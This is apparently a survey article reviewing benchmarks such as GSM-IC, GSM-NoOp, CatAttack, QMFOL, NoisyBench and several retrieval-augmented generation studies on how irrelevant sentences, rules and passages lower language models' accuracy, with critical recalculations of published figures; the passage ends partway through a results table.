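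The platform also uses AdvGLUE++, a much larger successor to AdvGLUE with 38,054 items. According to aiXamine's *SST2* page, the film-review items in AdvGLUE++ come from five methods that misspell or replace words. None of the five adds a tautology or a random link.

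## Irrelevant sentences in maths and logic problems

An irrelevant number in a maths problem, unlike a random string such as "KjPJJ2a7RB", gives a model something to use in its calculation. For example, if a boy picks 190 kiwis and five of them are small, he still has 190 kiwis, but a model may wrongly subtract the five.

Word problems also suit perturbation tests because each has one correct answer that a program can check, and a person can usually confirm, by working through the problem, that an added fact does not affect that answer. A wrong answer often shows what mistake the model made. A model that answers 185 has almost certainly subtracted the small kiwis, whereas a switch from entailment to neutral does not show what went wrong. Most school problems contain only the numbers needed to solve them, so a model trained on them has seen few examples where a number should be ignored.

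Much of this research alters problems from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school questions that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### GSM-IC: topic, names and numbers

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, called GSM-IC. It adds one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of the paper's prompting methods had solved. The sentences came from templates with gaps for a name and a number, which produced about 58,000 versions. The main experiments used a sample of 4,000.

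They varied three things: whether the sentence was on the same topic as the problem, whether it mentioned someone connected with a person in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. In one of the original problems, Jeanne wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She has 5 tickets, so she needs 8 more. Two invented sentences show the extremes:

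| Added sentence | Topic | Name | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's house is 900 metres from the library. | Different | New | Much larger |
| Jeanne's brother spent 6 tickets on the ghost train. | Same | Overlaps | Similar |

Neither sentence changes the answer, but the second could lead a model to add the brother's tickets to the cost of the rides and answer 14.

Shi and colleagues tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. With one worked example and step-by-step reasoning, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. All three factors made a difference:

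| Factor | Harder version | Easier version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Same: 63.1 | Different: 80.7 | 17.6 |
| Name | Overlaps: 68.3 | New: 76.6 | 8.3 |
| Number | Similar size: 70.2 | Very different: 74.6 | 4.4 |

*Accuracy in %, averaged over the other two factors.*

Topic mattered about four times as much as the size of the number. Even off-topic sentences lowered accuracy by about 14 points, although the way the researchers chose the problems may have inflated the drop a little. Some borderline problems were probably included because of a lucky correct answer, which any change of wording could undo.

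The paper also reports that the model solved only 6 of the 100 problems in every version it was given. This is less bad than it sounds, because each problem appeared in about 40 versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

Simple remedies helped. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and putting an irrelevant sentence in the worked example raised it to 76.8%. A third remedy was to generate 20 solutions and take the most common answer. In 99.7% of cases, at least one of the 20 was right, so the model could nearly always solve the altered problem but did not do so reliably. The first two remedies warn the model that something in the problem may be irrelevant, and people who ask real questions seldom know to give such a warning.

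### GSM-NoOp: clauses written for the problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used a distractor more closely tied to the calculation. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. For another test, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that seems relevant but requires no calculation.

The best-known example from GSM-Symbolic is a problem about kiwis. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

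| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 41% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 75% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |

The paper's headline drop of up to 65% is for Phi-3-mini. It is a drop in percentage points from the model's score on the original GSM8K, so it includes the effect of changing the names and numbers. The table better isolates the effect of the irrelevant clause by comparing templates with and without it.

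GPT-4o lost more points than the much older model did on GSM-IC. One likely reason is that the five small kiwis are part of the quantity the model has to add up, whereas a GSM-IC sentence usually introduces a separate quantity. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models tended to turn such statements into operations, often multiplying when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

The scores do not prove the researchers' conclusion that the models match patterns from their training data and cannot genuinely reason logically. A model that wrongly assumes every number must be used could reason correctly from that assumption and still get the kiwi problem wrong. And o1-preview ignored the clause in most cases.

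### Could the clauses be relevant?

People expect the details in a question to have a purpose, and some clauses in GSM-NoOp encourage that expectation. "But five of them were a bit smaller" could suggest that the small kiwis don't count. Another problem asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3, if the buyers intend to give away 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. The word "if" ties the donation to the question, so a person might reasonably think the questioner wants the difference for the remaining items.

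This objection does not cover every error. In a third problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The question is how much he should pay now, and the correct answer is $291. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is what the supplies would have cost last year, although the question is clearly about the current price.

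Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the inflation question specifies current prices, but they simply describe the donation as irrelevant. In their appendix, they reply to a different criticism, that several of the smaller differences between GSM8K and their rewritten problems could be due to chance. They give no human scores, which would be the best way to settle how often the clauses are ambiguous.

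Two experiments with solved examples partly address whether models fail because they are unsure what the questioner wanted. In one, the prompt contained eight solved problems from GSM-NoOp whose solutions ignored the extra clause. Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so this uncertainty is probably not the main cause of failure in these small models. In the other, the eight examples were solved versions of the same problem without the clause, and they did not generally fix the failures either. That result is harder to interpret, because a clause that appears only in the final version may look like a deliberate change.

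### GSM-DC: from one distractor to fifteen

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided much of this ambiguity by generating problems from graphs. Each point in a graph is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means the first is used to calculate the second. A program marks the path that leads to the answer and adds extra quantities outside it. An extra quantity can depend on one that the solution needs, but the solution never uses an extra quantity, so the answer cannot change. The program then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

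Here is a simple problem of this kind, with the wording tidied: "The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. How many Zion Markets does the Science Park have?" The answer is 4, and the sentence about the Engineering Campus is the distractor.

This design lets the researchers vary the number of distractors without changing the number of solution steps. They tested six models on problems with two to five steps and up to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Their main measure, step accuracy, counts a solution as correct only if every equation is right and uses quantities that the model has already defined. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to 15 reduced step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta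 and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1.

Those scores look very low for problems of this size, partly because the measure is strict. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so the drops are not directly comparable with those on GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp. Adding distractors also lengthens the problem, and this experiment has no separate control for length.

Yang and colleagues model the error rate as proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they estimate that δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The 0.49 estimate does not fit the scores above. With that exponent, going from 1 to 15 distractors should multiply the error rate by 15^0.49 ≈ 3.8, which would put it above 100%. It actually rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of only 1.4. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the full range, although errors did increase with more distractors, and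 faster on longer problems.

The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 generated problems with different amounts of distraction:

| Distractors in training | Test problems with distractors | Test problems without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| More | 65.8 | 69.4 |
| Most | 78.0 | 82.3 |

*Step accuracy in %, on problems no longer than those in training.*

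Training with the most distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors and did not lower it on clean ones. After similar training, BiDAF had become worse on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs, probably because it learned to ignore the last sentence. GSM-DC shuffles its sentences, so that shortcut would not work there. But shuffling doesn't explain why training with fewer distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by 13 to 15 points.

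The best of these models still solved only 18.6% of problems with distractors when the problems had 16 to 22 steps, more than any in training. A search method that generated several possible next steps and scored them with a second model raised this to 24.2%. The training and test distractors came from the same program, so the experiment does not show whether the model learned to ignore other kinds of irrelevant text.

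### CatAttack and the fact about cats

Results on GSM-IC suggest that an off-topic sentence does less harm than one on the same topic. CatAttack looks like an exception. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) report in the abstract of *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* that adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to any maths problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The Decoder's article *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* made the stronger claim that simple phrases like this one tripled error rates.

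The phrase came from a search for text that does harm, as AddAny's strings had. One language model proposed additions to maths problems, a cheaper model tried to solve the results, and the researchers kept the additions that led to wrong answers. The search succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems it tried, and 114 of those altered problems also misled a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. When people checked the successful changes, they found that only about 60% had kept the meaning of the original problem. From the changes that passed, the researchers chose three phrases that could go with any problem and tested them on a new sample of 225:

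| Added phrase | DeepSeek R1 | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of your earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| The fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

*Error rate as a multiple of the rate without a phrase. The distilled model is a smaller one trained on R1's outputs.*

The fact about cats had no measurable effect on R1 and raised the distilled model's error rate by about a quarter. Neither result supports the claim in the abstract. For R1, the most harmful phrase was the question about 175, which is more a wrong hint than an irrelevant remark. In one geometry problem, R1's working ran into contradictions and included the remark that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175", and R1 settled on 175 instead of the correct answer, 61.

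The tripling comes from the last row, which counts a problem as a failure if any of the three phrases produced a wrong answer. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% by this measure. But three phrases give the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on a single run, three independent runs with no phrase would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the distilled model gives about 8.2%, compared with the reported 8.0%. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, which would lower both expected figures, so the phrases may still have had some effect, but the combined rates are weak evidence for it.

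The separate rows are more informative, but they are based on few errors. An error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is three or four wrong answers per run, and doubling that rate adds three or four more.

Rajeev and colleagues also found that the phrases often made responses longer. R1's response was at least 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases and at least twice as long in 16%. For o1, the figures were 26% and 10%. The paper does not give the rates for running the original problem again, so some of the increase may be ordinary variation.

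### QMFOL: irrelevant rules in logic problems

The most recent results come from logic. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generate a set of rules and facts and ask a model whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. One rule might be that every student who has passed the final exam and is enrolled in the capstone course can graduate.

The distractors are extra rules that share a property with the rules needed to solve the problem. One method copies a rule and replaces one of its properties with a new property. For example, an added rule might be that every student who has passed the final exam and owns a bicycle can graduate. This rule looks useful, but it doesn't help decide who can graduate because no other sentence mentions bicycles.

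A language model translates the rules into English. To catch mistakes, the researchers have it translate the English back into logic and use a theorem prover to check that the answer is still the same. They also read 50 of the problems themselves and found no inconsistencies.

The benchmark has 2,880 problems, with equal numbers containing 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 distractors. Since there are three possible answers, guessing would score about 33%.

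| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors | Total drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 13.4 |
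| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7 | 73.1 | 66.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.4 | 26.4 |

A high score without distractors did not guarantee robustness to them. Qwen3.5-27B scored almost 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on before distractors were added, but about 2 points lower afterwards.

The clearest comparison comes from the two models tested with reasoning both on and off. Turning reasoning on reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's drop from 21.5 points to 2.6 and GPT-5.4's from 13.4 to 1.7. But reasoning did not guarantee a small drop, since Qwen3-32B also used it and lost more than any other model.

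Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop is too small to distinguish from chance. Each column covers 576 problems, and the model got 2 wrong without distractors and 7 wrong with twenty. Even if it lost five correct answers and gained none, the most lopsided split possible, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Since the model's score was nearly perfect without distractors, the test may also be too easy to reveal a weakness in the strongest models.

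Some answers improved when the researchers added distractors. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning got one problem about animals wrong in its original form but right when it included five extra rules. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can sometimes stimulate deeper thinking. Random variation is a simpler explanation, because the main scores use one response per problem.

Twenty extra rules also make a problem longer, by about 600 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. To check whether length caused the drop, the researchers added 600 tokens of filler, labelled "Unimportant Content", to the problems without distractors. They ran this control on Qwen3-32B, the model with the largest drop:

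| Version of the problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% |
| With filler | 75.7% |
| With 20 distractor rules | 50.4% |

The filler lowered accuracy by only 1 point, while irrelevant rules of about the same total length lowered it by 26. Length alone therefore explains almost none of the drop for this model, although it may matter more in inputs of many thousands of tokens. This control does not isolate which feature of the rules caused the drop, because a model can ignore text labelled as unimportant much more easily than a set of plausible rules. Adding twenty rules about an unrelated subject would show how much of the drop depends on the irrelevant rules sharing properties with the real ones.

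## Random and related passages in question answering with retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages that may be relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The language model then uses them to answer the question.

When the search step makes a mistake, it usually returns a passage that is on the right topic but lacks the answer, and rarely returns random text. Many search programs turn the question and every stored passage into vectors and rank the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's vector. For a question about a *Star Wars* spaceship, a page about that spaceship ranks highly whether or not it contains the answer, while a page about Android phones has almost no chance of ranking highly. Later benchmarks such as NoisyBench include on-topic passages without the answer, known as hard negatives.

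Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, use the question of who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. The evidence is a passage about Han winning the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. Other passages could accompany it:

| Kind of passage | What it says |
|---|---|
| Random | When each version of Android came out |
| Related | The Falcon has changed owners several times |
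| Hard negative | Han and Chewbacca lost the ship to thieves and later got it back |
| Contradicting | Han won the ship from Boba Fett |

*The first three come from the paper, and the last is invented for comparison.*

The hard negative mentions people who had the ship before Han recovered it but does not name the owner the question asks about. Researchers often group related passages with hard negatives, and Cuconasu and colleagues call both "distracting".

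Given only the evidence, the model wrongly answered "Han Solo". It gave the same wrong answer when the researchers added the related passage and the hard negative. With two random passages instead, it correctly answered "Lando Calrissian". This example illustrates the paper's surprising claim that random text can help, though one example is only weak evidence for it.

### Passages that change a model's answer

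Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, started from what a model already believed. They asked it a question without any passages, recorded its answer, and then asked again with one irrelevant passage. They built three kinds of passage, illustrated here with a question about the birthplace of the basketball player Julius Erving:

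- **Unrelated:** a Wikipedia passage about someone else's home in Baltimore.
- **Partly related:** a paragraph about Erving that omits his birthplace, followed by an introduction to Baltimore.
- **Related:** a passage by GPT-4 Turbo that links Erving to Baltimore, for example through a memorable game he played there.

None of these says that Erving was born in Baltimore. For the "unrelated" passages, the researchers chose the passage about another person that best matched the question, so these passages are far from random. The related passages matched the question about as well as the top search result from Wikipedia, so a real search could plausibly return passages like them.

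The model then chose between its earlier answer, the misleading one and "I'm not sure". These are the results on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works:

| Model | Passage | Chose the misleading answer | Chose "I'm not sure" | Kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated | 8.2 | 9.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Related | 15.0 | 9.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unrelated | 5.5 | 72.3 | 22.2 |
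| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Related | 22.5 | 28.3 | 49.2 |
| Gemini Pro | Unrelated | 5.3 | 74.2 | 20.5 |
| Gemini Pro | Related | 10.3 | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Unrelated | 72.2 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Related | 83.5 | 0.9 | 15.6 |

*Share of questions in %. The last column is the remainder after the two published figures.*

Related passages misled every model more often than unrelated passages did, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble distinguishing related but irrelevant text from useful text. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro kept their original answers about twice as often with a related passage as with an unrelated one, because they gave unsure responses much less often. If a tester counts every abandoned answer as a failure, including those replaced by an unsure response, the unrelated passages harmed these two models more.

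With one related passage, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the misleading answer 22.5% of the time. Adding a passage that supported the model's original answer cut this to 1.7%. With three related passages and one supporting passage, the rate was 5.5%. In the same three-to-one setting, Llama 2 7B chose the misleading answer 42.4% of the time when it picked from a list, but only 14.1% when it wrote its own answer. Listing the misleading answer as an option seems to be part of what makes the test hard.

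Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore irrelevant information made little difference here, though the same instruction had helped on GSM-IC's maths problems. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more likely to choose the misleading answer.

### When random passages seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues measured language models' accuracy on 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They then added either random passages from a collection of 21 million or the passages without the answer that a search program ranked highest. A response counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers.

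| Model | No passages | Evidence only | 1 related | 1 random | 8 related | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.2 | 56.4 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| MPT 7B | 12.1 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Phi-2 | 4.9 | 44.4 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.8 | 43.3 | 36.0 | 40.9 | 24.2 | 37.0 |

*Accuracy in %. The last four columns show accuracy with the evidence plus the added passages, placing the evidence next to the question.*

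Every model scored 8 to 19 points higher with eight random passages added than with eight related ones. It is less clear that random passages help. Adding eight of them raised MPT's score by almost 8 points but lowered Falcon's by 6, and Llama 2 needed 14 to gain 2 points. When the researchers put the evidence first, so that eight random passages separated it from the question, Llama 2's score fell from 56.4% to 31.1%.

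The abstract's claim that random documents improve accuracy "by up to 35%" refers to a relative gain in a different experiment. In that experiment, the model received whatever the search program returned, whether or not it included the answer. With four search results, Llama 2's accuracy was 18.7%. Adding 15 random passages raised it to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points.

Reddit posts and strings of random words also raised accuracy, so the content of the extra text is unlikely to explain the improvement. Cuconasu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra text may stop the model's attention from concentrating on too few words.

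Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, found a more ordinary explanation. They first reproduced the original results, including the gain for Llama 2, and then examined the prompt. It asked for at most five tokens, told the model to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer, and left out the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message to a chat model. The setup also cut off every reply after 15 tokens.

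These conditions spoiled many answers that had nothing to do with distraction. Given only the evidence, Llama 3 often wrote a row of underscores as if leaving a blank to fill in. Other replies ended before reaching the answer. The researchers then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed both the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option:

| Model | Original prompt: evidence only | Original prompt: 14 random | Revised prompt: evidence only | Revised prompt: 14 random |
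|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

*Accuracy in %.*

With the revised prompt, 14 random passages lowered every model's score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Llama 3's apparent gain of 53 points had come almost entirely from a broken baseline. With a second wording of the prompt, random passages still raised Qwen2.5's score by about 2 points.

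It is unclear whether the benefit depends on compressing the models, as the original study did to save memory. Mazuryk and colleagues report that it persists without compression, but the uncompressed Llama 2 in the table gains only 0.1 points under the original prompt. They tested the revised prompt only with random passages, so we don't know how much of the original drop from related passages came from the same formatting problems.

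### Scoring how distracting a passage is

"Related" covers passages that do very different amounts of harm. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score each passage separately. They show a model a question *q* and an irrelevant passage *p*, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The score is the probability that it does anything else:

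DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*).

A score near 0 means the model almost certainly declines to answer, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers anyway. The calculation takes little compute because it only needs the probability of one fixed reply.

The score is also high when a model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory, even though the passage did not mislead it. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, because this tendency should affect all of those passages' scores similarly.

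They checked the ranking by adding a passage to the evidence. "Weak" passages scored below 0.2 and "hard" ones above 0.8:

| Model | Accuracy with evidence only | Drop with a weak passage | Drop with a hard passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
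| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

*Accuracy in % and drops in points, averaged over both orders of the two passages.*

Hard passages lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average and weak ones by 2.7. The hard passages are model-selected distractors, so 9.4 points is not the expected drop from a typical search error. The selection does not depend much on which model is used, because scores from different models correlated strongly and a passage that distracted one model tended to distract the others.

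The scores also show that better search can return irrelevant passages that are more distracting. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a second program to reorder the results made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting, since a passage that gets past a stronger filter has to look more like an answer.

Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passages: passages on a related topic, passages about a hypothetical situation, denials of a wrong answer, and wrong answers hedged with words such as "may". The hedged wrong answers had the highest average score of the four, and the passages on a related topic had the lowest. For about 48% of questions, the most distracting passage came from a method other than the standard search with reordering.

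Training on the most distracting passages helped mostly on questions where no passage contained the answer. After training on 800 questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 32.0% of such questions correctly, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When a passage did contain the answer, it scored 59.8%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training. Training on distracting passages seems to have made the model rely more on its memory when the passages were no use, but also made it slightly worse at using passages that contained the answer.

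### Irrelevant or contradicting?

One of the written distractors concerns the film that features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". It describes a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, while the evidence passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. Given both passages, Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This is a clear reading error, because the distractor itself rejects that answer.

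If the passage had stated that the song came from *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the model would have had two conflicting sources. It could have chosen the more plausible one or used its own memory, but careful reading alone would not show which was correct. A passage that asserts a false answer therefore tests which source a model relies on, which is a different ability from ignoring irrelevant text. That ability also matters in practice, because search engines do return false and outdated pages.

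The difference in scores is enormous. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, added different kinds of text to the evidence for the same multiple-choice questions:

| Added to the evidence | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Related passages without the answer | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| Off-topic passages | 88.7 | 86.6 |
| Sentences made of random words | 89.9 | 88.1 |
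| Passages asserting a false answer | 45.6 | 34.0 |

*Average accuracy in % over seven datasets.*

False answers lowered the two models' scores by 41 and 53 points, while related passages lowered them by only 1 to 3. Both models did worse with the evidence and a false answer together than with no passages (51.6% and 43.0%). The drop was probably larger because every question listed two false answers among its options. A benchmark that averages results for contradicting and irrelevant passages would mostly measure the effect of the contradictions.

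Off-topic text and random words also produce small gains in this test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains partly to more standard answer formats, which fits the finding that formatting problems had caused most of the earlier benefit.

In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) also found lower accuracy with contradicting passages than with irrelevant ones. For each of 500 trivia questions, they shuffled up to five evidence passages together with five others and gave Mistral 7B the first five. The model scored 71.4% when the extra passages came from other questions and 41.6% when they supported a plausible wrong answer. Having the model rate the passages first and keep the five most relevant raised the scores to 78.2% and 47.8%, leaving the gap almost unchanged. A passage that asserts a false answer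 is highly relevant to the question, so a relevance filter is unlikely to remove it.

Related text can even help. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how a sentence placed before "The capital of Germany is" changes a model's internal score for "Berlin". Stating that the capital of Germany is Munich lowered the score by 2.6, and "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1. Stating that the capital of France is Paris raised it by 1.8. The sentence about France contains no evidence about Germany, but it shows the model what kind of answer to give. A hard negative also resembles the question, but it contains something that could be mistaken for the answer.

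### Do newer models still mind the difference?

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared related and random passages on larger models. The table covers trivia questions that each model could already answer without any passages:

| Passages | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 90.4 | 89.8 | 93.8 |
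| Evidence and three related | 82.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Evidence and three random | 87.7 | 90.6 | 93.6 |
| One related, no evidence | 8.4 | 34.7 | 48.8 |
| One random, no evidence | 1.7 | 38.8 | 33.9 |

*Accuracy in %.*

When the evidence was present, related passages lowered scores by 5 to 8 points and random ones by less than 3. Without the evidence, random passages lowered scores more than related ones for Gemma and Qwen. Given only a random passage, Gemma declined to answer 97.6% of the time and almost never answered wrongly. Given only a related passage, it declined 61.8% of the time and answered wrongly 29.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also less accurate with random passages and gave more false answers with related ones.

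Gemma's refusals seem to come largely from its training to follow instructions. An earlier version without that training answered 89.4% of the same questions correctly with a random passage and 79.5% with a related one. Whether refusing is a fault depends on the user. Someone who wants answers based only on company documents would prefer a refusal to a correct answer from memory.

According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, retrieved documents that did not contain the answer lowered scores on factual questions by 30% to 40% relative to using no documents. Training on questions accompanied by irrelevant documents reduced the relative drop to 10%.

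In the studies described so far, related passages may also have differed from random ones in length or style. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove any such difference in *MUDDLE*. For 270 questions about long documents, such as reports and manuals, they added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The hard negatives shared the source document's topic but did not contain the answer. The random documents were hard negatives for other questions, so both groups had the same origin and similar lengths.

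| Model | Source only | 2 hard negatives | 2 random | 4 hard negatives | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

*Accuracy in %.*

Hard negatives lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random documents did, a statistically significant difference when the two- and four-document results were combined (*p* = 0.016). The other two models showed no consistent gap. Averaged over all three models, hard negatives lowered accuracy by 1.1 points more than random documents with two documents and 1.7 points more with four, or about three to five questions out of 270.

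Even this small gap has other possible causes. The inputs with hard negatives were still about 11% longer with two documents and 6% longer with four, and each model answered each question only once. Some of the random documents also shared the source's topic by chance, which could hide part of a real difference.

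## Stray documents, chat logs and instructions in NoisyBench and DistractionIF

In MUDDLE, hard negatives did only slightly more harm than random documents. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report much larger differences in *Lost in the Noise*. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds random documents, unrelated chat logs or hard negatives to questions from eleven existing datasets. A second benchmark, DistractionIF, tests whether models act on leftover comments that look like instructions.

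### How NoisyBench is built

| Category | Datasets | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | SealQA, MultihopRAG, Musique | Answer factual questions from documents |
| Reasoning | BBEH-Mini, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond | Solve logic puzzles, competition maths and advanced science questions |
| Alignment | Self-Awareness, Survival-Instinct, BBQ | Answer multiple-choice questions that look for harmful tendencies or social stereotypes |
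| Tool use | TauBench Retail, TauBench Airline | Serve a simulated customer with a company's software tools |

Some of this material was already difficult. Even with tools, GPT-5 reached only 43.2% on one part of *SealQA*, which tests models with noisy search results.

For the random settings, Lee and colleagues gave each question either 100 documents on assorted subjects or 20 logs from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The three retrieval datasets already contained some hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Lee and colleagues instructed it to write a long document that matched the question's topic and style but didn't change the correct answer. The distractor always comes before the question and is longer than 12,000 tokens in most datasets.

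A language model then filtered the written distractors, first discarding those that altered the question and then those that contained or implied the answer. This removed 2.7% of the samples and left 2,766 questions for each setting. The written distractors are not model-selected.

The filter may have been weak. Its published prompts call the distractor an "incorrect option" and ask, for example, whether it is a date when the correct answer is a date. Those prompts suit a multiple-choice option but not a long document. Lee and colleagues do not mention any checks by people.

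### The drops, and how to average them

Lee and colleagues average the eleven scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. The table shows the relative drops they published and, in brackets, the drops in the arithmetic mean, recalculated from their scores.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0 (7.5) | 19.6 (16.1) | 38.3 (28.9) |
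| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 (8.2) | 19.3 (17.1) | 35.4 (26.1) |
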